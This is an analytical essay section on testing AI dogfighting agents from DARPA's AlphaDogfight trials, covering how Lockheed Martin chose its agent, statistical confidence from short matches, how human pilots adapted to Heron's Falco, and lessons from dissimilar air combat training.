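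The evolutionary account may not suit an air force preparing for one particular enemy. It describes which tactics would spread if everyone copied whatever was winning, but the air force would rather know what beats its own agent.

### How Lockheed Martin chose its agent

Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin used careful internal testing to choose their agent for the AlphaDogfight final. Early on, they selected agents with a benchmark of 25 fights against each of five opponents. For the final, they put thirteen versions of PHANG-MAN through the three-opponent test described earlier. Each version flew 50 starting positions from both sides against each opponent, and its score was its wins minus its losses.

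| Version | Against the first version | Against the conservative shooter | Against the aggressive shooter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +7 | +5 | +52 |
| 2 | +38 | +1 | +17 | +56 |
| 3 | +23 | +13 | +27 | +63 |
| 4 | +42 | +13 | +12 | +67 |
| 5 | +35 | +13 | +29 | +77 |
| 6 | +35 | +25 | +35 | +95 |
| 7 | +34 | +31 | +46 | +111 |
| 8 | +38 | +28 | +32 | +98 |
| 9a | +38 | +32 | +46 | +116 |
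| 9b | +49 | +36 | +49 | +134 |
| 10 | +43 | +12 | +36 | +91 |
| 11a | +46 | +36 | +37 | +119 |
| 11b | +47 | +43 | +36 | +126 |

The team entered version 9b, which had the best total but lost the final to Heron's agent.

The table is good evidence that the agents improved. Version 9b finished 82 points ahead of version 1, nearly four times the standard error of the gap if the fights were independent. But 9b may not have been the best of the later versions, since its lead over 11b was 8 points, with a standard error of about 19. Six versions, including 11b, finished within two standard errors of 9b. If all seven had been equally good, the top scorer would typically have finished 18 or 19 points above their average by chance, and 9b finished 20 above.

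The choice of opponents was probably a bigger problem than luck. 9b switched between several policies, including the two shooters, and the first version also contained the conservative shooter. So the test mostly measured how well PHANG-MAN could beat its own component policies. The team had also trained both shooters with inflated health, so they may well have shared PHANG-MAN's habit of breaking off head-on attacks too early. In that case, neither would have exploited it the way Heron's agent did.

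The starting positions differed too. The selection fights were split evenly among offensive, neutral and defensive starts, but every knockout fight started neutral. Only about a third of the selection fights therefore started the same way as the knockout fights, and the published totals don't separate the three kinds of start.

None of this shows that the team chose wrongly. Nobody has published results of fights between the other twelve versions and Heron's agent, and 11b might have lost just as badly. Version 9b did well against most outsiders. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* reports that Lockheed Martin came second when the eight teams fought one another on the second day.

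It had come sixth on the first day, against APL's agents, and moved up four places when the opponents changed. The organisers weighted the first day at 20% and the second at 80%. Aurora finished one point ahead of PhysicsAI on the second day, but the weighting kept PhysicsAI third in the combined score. As a result, PhysicsAI faced Lockheed Martin in the semi-final and Aurora faced Heron.

### How much a short match proves

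A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For five wins out of five, the lower end is the win rate at which a clean sweep would happen only 2.5% of the time, and $0.478^5 = 0.025$. The same method, known as the exact binomial interval, gives these ranges:

| Result | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|
| 5 wins in 5 fights | 48% to 100% |
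| 16 wins in 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 80 wins in 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 wins in 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Heron's 16–4 win over Lockheed Martin could therefore reflect anything from a small advantage to an overwhelming one. The 5–0 result against Banger does not strictly rule out an even match.

Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5 to 0, so the human matches didn't separate the two agents. Five fights were unlikely to do so, because an agent that would lose one fight in five to a pilot still has a 33% chance of winning five in a row. An agent would have to win 36 straight to put the lower end of the interval above 90%.

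More fights against one opponent narrow the interval only for that opponent. A claim about opponents in general depends more on how many different opponents the agent has fought. Suppose an agent beats all seven of its rivals in an eight-team contest, with enough fights against each that no result is in doubt. If the rivals were a random sample of all the teams that might have entered, the interval for the share of those teams it would beat would still be 59% to 100%. That interval doesn't apply to an enemy that picks its tactics with this agent in mind, because such an enemy isn't randomly sampled.

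### What a sound external test would need

The opponents should come from teams that share no code, training pool or reward design with the agent's developers, and ideally from teams that trained in different simulators. Ten snapshots of one rival are little better than one opponent. A neutral host should keep the agents sealed, because an opponent is no longer held out once developers change their own agent in response to a result against it. By that standard, the second and third days of the AlphaDogfight final were a much better test than the first, since DeMay and colleagues had given teams APL's agents to train against. Even in the later rounds, the opponents weren't fully held out, because the teams had met in an online round robin three months earlier and Lockheed Martin had trained against imitations of its rivals.

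Selecting an agent and measuring its strength require separate sets of opponents. Lockheed Martin used the same set for both, so 9b's +134 probably overstates its strength, since any advantage specific to those opponents that helped it rank first would also have raised its score.

The host should draw the starting positions at random from a wide range of speeds, altitudes and geometries, and keep them secret until the fights begin. Agents should fly each start from both sides, as the Lockheed Martin team did, and the host should break down the results by type of start. An overall average could obscure the fact that an agent is excellent from a neutral start but helpless when an opponent is behind it.

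The host should also train several exploiters against each agent, with a stated training budget, because none of the held-out opponents were trained to beat that agent. KataGo would have passed a test against other Go programs of its day, but it lost to adversaries trained specifically against it.

Finally, the host should publish the full table of wins, losses, draws and number of fights for every pairing, so that readers can calculate whichever rating they trust. About 400 fights per pairing would put the margin of error near 5 percentage points. For eight agents that comes to 11,200 fights, or at most 39 days of simulated flying, compared with the 31 years Heron claims for training its agent. Training the exploiters would take far more computation than the round robin, but still less than training the agents did if the proportions from Go and wrestling hold.

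Parts of this already exist. Anne and colleagues pool the final players from every method and training run into one tournament, so that all face the same opponents. The team, which includes several employees of the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, reports win rates, Elo ranks and worst-case results side by side. But their games are Pong and simple chases, and all the players come from variants of one algorithm. Sun and Tan's open simulator, BVR Sim, could give independent air-combat teams a shared environment for long-range fights.

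## Human pilots who adapt to an AI opponent

A human pilot can lose a fight, work out why, and fly the next one differently, but most agents can't. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the AlphaDogfight rules barred the agents, but not the pilot, from learning during the events. A frozen policy still responds to its opponent within a fight, but it carries nothing over, so a habit that loses it one fight will remain in the next.

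A series of fights against a person is therefore an easy way to test whether an agent can be exploited. If the agent repeats a mistake that the pilot can recognise and exploit, the pilot's results should improve, though they can also improve for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Three things a pilot may be learning

A pilot who flies against an agent in a simulator may be getting used to the agent, the simulator or the equipment. Only what the pilot learns about the agent is likely to help against the same agent in the air.

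| What the pilot learns | Example | Helps against a different agent in the same simulator? | Helps against the same agent in the air? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's habits | It opens with a head-on attack | Only if the other agent shares the habit | Yes, if it keeps the habit |
| The simulator's quirks | The gun hits instantly | Yes | No |
| The equipment | Judging distance in a headset | Yes | No |

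To separate learning about a particular agent from general improvement, a tester could first let two groups of pilots practise against scripted opponents until their results level off. One group would then fly a series of fights against the agent, while the other flew the same number against a different agent. Finally, both groups would fight the first agent. If the group that had already fought it did better, those pilots had learned something specific to that agent.

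A pilot learns slowly from wins and losses alone. If a new tactic raises the chance of winning from 10% to 30%, and the pilot flies five fights with each tactic, the new one has only about a two-in-three chance of winning more fights than the old one. A pilot learns much faster by watching how the agent flies. If the agent always attacks head-on, the pilot can see the head-on attack in the first few seconds of the first fight.

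### The match of August 2020

Banger, the pilot who faced Heron's agent Falco after the AlphaDogfight final, flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he had watched Falco's earlier fights.

All five fights started neutral, at different altitudes. Banger began with the standard F-16 plan of surviving the merge and then manoeuvring for a shot from behind. Falco shot at the merge instead. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, describes one counter Banger tried between the first fight and the last. When Falco flew straight at him, he dodged, but Falco turned in behind him more easily than a human pilot could have.

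After four losses, Banger told the broadcast audience that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working". He was losing most of his health in the first turn, so he planned to reduce the separation between the aircraft and stay away from Falco's nose, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

In the fifth fight Banger manoeuvred aggressively out of plane, turning up or down out of the plane of his opponent's turn. The attacker then has to roll and pull into a new plane before it can aim, which is awkward with a gun cone only 2° wide. He survived the early merges this way. The Next Web reports that he pulled up to 9g, passed 500 miles an hour and dropped to 13,000 feet, and that for a few seconds Falco couldn't get its gun low enough to shoot. Falco then got behind him, closed to within 3,000 feet and shot him down,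 and he finished the five fights without hitting it once.

Ben Bell of Heron told Aviation Week that Banger was using that descent to exploit a weakness in Heron's agents, which had flown through the hard deck almost half the time when defending in earlier trials. If so, Banger was targeting a weakness that Heron had already addressed by making avoiding the hard deck its main aim for the final. But the plan Banger announced beforehand, as The Next Web quotes it, doesn't mention the hard deck. At 13,000 feet he was also still 12,000 feet above it, so unless the fight went much lower before the kill, it didn't test whether the fix worked.

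### How far five fights show adaptation

Banger certainly changed his tactics, but it is less clear whether he got better at fighting Falco, partly because the accounts differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he lasted longer in each successive round. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the match, say that he survived the early merges only in the fifth round.

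The disagreement matters because steadily longer fights would be good evidence that something had changed, while a single long fight at the end is weak evidence. If skill played no part and the five fight lengths fell in random order, each fight would outlast the one before it in only one match out of 120, but the last would be the longest in one match out of five. DARPA put the recording online, so anyone could settle the question by timing the fights.

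Steady improvement still wouldn't show that Banger had learned Falco's habits. Each fight started at a different altitude, which may have affected how long it lasted. Banger may also have lasted longer by flying more defensively, which brings a pilot no closer to a kill.

Banger was also learning the equipment. According to a second-hand account from a forum user, MigBuster (2020), Banger told Heron that he had had about two days of practice in virtual reality. APL had worked with current and former pilots to design the headset's display to match the information that Falco received. But according to Overt Defense, perfect information could be only partly simulated for a person. An agent receives its opponent's exact closing speed as a number, whereas Banger had to find it on the display while looking for the other aircraft.

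The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) cites an analysis by the former F-16 pilot C.W. Lemoine, who says that fighter pilots don't practise dogfighting in simulators because they can't feel the g-forces and have a restricted view. But the lack of g-forces also helped Banger. Sandboxx News notes that his 9g turns in the last fight would have taken a heavy physical toll in a real jet.

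Lemoine also noticed that Banger passed up shots from the front and kept manoeuvring for one from behind. The simulator needed no trigger pull, so Banger would have done damage just by pointing his aircraft's nose at Falco during a pass. He said afterwards that he wasn't comfortable taking that kind of shot or flying where he might hit something, and that the AI exploited this. Years of training under safety rules had narrowed what he was willing to try, much as a restricted set of controls narrows an exploiter's search.

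The 5–0 score is also weak evidence that people do worse than machines against Falco. The Center for Public Integrity counts 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco against other programs, so it lost 7% of the fights that weren't draws. If Banger had the same 7% chance of winning each fight, a 5–0 loss would still happen about 70% of the time.

### The player who shot Falco down

Some observers thought that an experienced flight simulator player would do better than Banger. To test this, Lemoine arranged for the winner of a charity dogfighting tournament in the video game *Digital Combat Simulator* to fight Falco. A player named Sungho, who flies as "Ace", won the tournament and fought Falco in January 2021.

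*Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (Overt Defense, 2021) reports that Ace lost the first several of five fights against Falco but scored one kill, the first by a human pilot against the AI. Heron congratulated him and said he had shown "human adaptability and real-time learning that AI does not have (yet)". Heron was also pleased that Falco "did not totally fall apart as Ace honed his approach", and thought a best of seven would have been interesting.

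The article doesn't specify what Ace changed, which fight he won, or which simulator and rules the match used. Before the tournament, MigBuster expected a one-on-one fight with guns, similar to Banger's. If the match used the game's own flight model instead of APL's, Falco was flying an unfamiliar aircraft, and its loss might be due more to the change of simulator than to its tactics.

Heron's engineers, who know the agent well, evidently thought that Ace improved during the match. The score adds little evidence of this. If he lost at least the first three fights, his kill came in the fourth or fifth, but a single lucky kill would fall in one of the last two fights 40% of the time. The score also doesn't show that Ace was better than Banger. The two men scored one kill in ten fights between them, and if they had been equally good, either was equally likely to get it. Even an opponent with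 a 7% chance of a kill in each fight, as other programs had, would score at least one in five fights about 30% of the time.

Ace had two advantages over Banger. He was used to dogfighting on a computer, so he probably had less to learn about the simulator and the controls. He also had five months to study the recording of Banger's fights, though the article doesn't say whether he did. A pilot who arrives with a plan based on recordings has adapted to the agent, just like one who improvises between rounds, and an enemy air force would prepare the same way.

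### Other matches between pilots and agents

In *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation*, Behr mentions an earlier match in which an AI system called ALPHA beat an experienced combat flight instructor in 2016. Behr doesn't give the number of fights or say whether the instructor's results changed, so we can't tell from this example whether the instructor adapted to the AI.

The flights of the X-62A, DARPA's AI-controlled F-16, offer little evidence of whether pilots adapt to an AI opponent, although both aircraft were real. SlashGear reports that, according to the programme's manager, the flights were meant to show that such agents could be tested safely. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* says that the winner of the dogfights remains undisclosed. The developers also kept updating the agents, so if a pilot's results had stayed level, it could have meant that the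 pilot learned nothing or that both sides improved at the same rate.

Futurism describes an arrangement that could better separate the three kinds of learning. A pilot flew a real aircraft while an augmented-reality headset displayed an opponent controlled by an agent from EpiSci, one of the AlphaDogfight teams. The pilot feels real g-forces, has less new equipment to get used to because the aircraft is familiar, and cannot collide with the virtual opponent. The tester can keep the agent frozen for as many flights as the budget allows. But the opponent's aerodynamics and gun are still simulated, so a pilot could learn their quirks.

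### Pilots and exploiters as testers

A pilot gets far less practice than an exploiter gets in training. If a fight lasts two minutes and resetting takes another minute, a pilot who flies four hours a day can complete 400 fights in a five-day week. An exploiter trained against Heron's agent, at the lower of the two training budgets estimated earlier, would make 120 million decisions. At ten decisions a second, that is 100,000 two-minute fights, which would take the pilot about five years.

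Pilots can choose what to try more efficiently than an exploiter that starts from random controls, which has to learn that aircraft can turn before it can find a useful turn. A pilot already knows hundreds of manoeuvres from outside the training population and can guess from one fight which are worth trying. People can also find patterns in recordings without flying. Janes reports that Heron replayed its agent's flights and held debriefs with a subcontractor to identify problems, and the Go expert who beat KataGo learned his attack from game records.

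Pilots are poor at finding weaknesses that take machine precision to exploit. Banger said he had to observe each change, rethink his plan, decide, and then move the stick and throttle, while the agent adjusted almost at once. Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* quotes him as saying that the technology can think and react faster than a person "in a precise, pristine environment". If an exploit requires ten exact corrections a second, no pilot will find it, but an enemy's uncrewed aircraft might use it. Repeatedly beating human pilots therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe from other agents.

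A pilot's win is more useful to a tester than an exploiter's win by the same margin. The pilot won with imprecise control and little practice, so the weakness is probably easy to reach and others could be taught to use it. The win also provides a starting point for training an exploiter. A tester could save the positions from a fight like the one Ace won, begin training a few seconds before the kill, and gradually move the start earlier. The exploiter would have wins to learn from immediately, and the tester could eventually measure how often the pilot's idea works.

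After the 2020 match, DARPA planned to move the headset cockpit to Nellis Air Force Base. Overt Defense reported that other pilots could try it there and that Banger might get a rematch. A series with many pilots could measure learning as well as skill. If one pilot won one of the first ten fights and three of the last ten, chance could easily explain the improvement. If ten pilots averaged the same improvement, their combined wins would rise from 10 in 100 fights to 30 in 100, a difference nearly four times its standard error.

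### Training against unlike opponents

Air forces have faced the limits of practising against themselves before. In the early 1960s, American fighter pilots normally trained against aircraft of their own type, so F-4 Phantom pilots fought other Phantoms, which were large, smoky and flown by people with the same training. Over North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, Phantom crews met MiG-17s and MiG-21s, which were smaller, more agile and harder to see. American results were far worse than in Korea.

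The remedy was dissimilar air combat training, in which pilots practise against a different type of aircraft that stands in for the enemy's. The Air Force's interceptor squadrons began this training in 1966. After a critical review in 1968, the Navy founded its Fighter Weapons School, TOPGUN. The school used the subsonic A-4 Skyhawk to represent the slower Soviet fighters and the F-5E for the MiG-21.

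When air combat resumed in 1972, the Navy's ratio of kills to losses rose above 20 to 1, then settled at 12.5 to 1 by 1973. The Air Force, whose Phantom squadrons had not yet adopted the training, saw no improvement over the same period. The comparison suggests that practice against dissimilar opponents helps, but it rests on very few losses. With 25 kills, a second loss would halve the ratio from 25 to 12.5. TOPGUN also gave its students more and better general instruction in dogfighting, so the choice of opponent can't explain all of the Navy's improvement.

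The AlphaDogfight agents trained in F-16s against other F-16s, much as the Phantom crews had trained against other Phantoms. Adding other aircraft to the opponent pool is fairly easy in a simulator, and the study of teams of F-16s and A-4s already mixes two types. But this copies only part of the Navy's remedy, because an instructor in a Skyhawk also thought about how to beat a Phantom with it. If the policies flying the varied aircraft all came from the same self-play run, they might share the same blind spots. Human pilots, or agents from an unrelated developer, would come closer to doing what the instructor did.

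The Navy also knew which aircraft it was preparing for. A developer who doesn't know which aircraft an enemy's agent will fly, or how the agent learned, has to choose a wide range of stand-ins and accept that some of them won't resemble it.

### Retraining between fights

The asymmetry is arguably artificial, because developers can retrain an agent after it loses. Heron did something similar between the AlphaDogfight events, when it worked on keeping its agents above the hard deck. Heron also qualified its remark about real-time learning with "yet", which suggests that later agents might learn in real time.

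Learning directly from a handful of fights would be much harder. At ten decisions a second, five two-minute fights give an agent 6,000 decisions to learn from, while Heron's agent trained on about four billion. An ordinary reinforcement learning update from so little experience would hardly change the policy, and an update large enough to change it might damage other skills. A more practical method is to build an opponent that imitates the pilot's new tactic, add it to the pool, and train for days in the simulator. That would work between missions but not between two fights on the same afternoon.

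Retraining can also make an agent lose other skills, as it did with the simulated runner, or fix only one version of a weakness, as it did with KataGo. Each retrained agent would also need checking before anyone trusted it to fly a real aircraft near people.

Developers could instead prepare several agents in advance and switch between them. Heron's league, for example, already contained 102 agents. A pilot who had learned one agent's habits would have to work out which agent was flying before using that knowledge. But every agent in the rotation would have to be good enough to use, and pilots could still exploit any weakness that all the agents share.

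If an agent learns from its enemies, they can partly control what it learns. The Aviationist warns that an attacker could corrupt the learning process so that the system learns a wrong behaviour, which the attacker could exploit later. A pilot could do this without touching the software, for instance by repeatedly breaking off to the left in minor encounters until the agent expects it, and then breaking right in an important fight.
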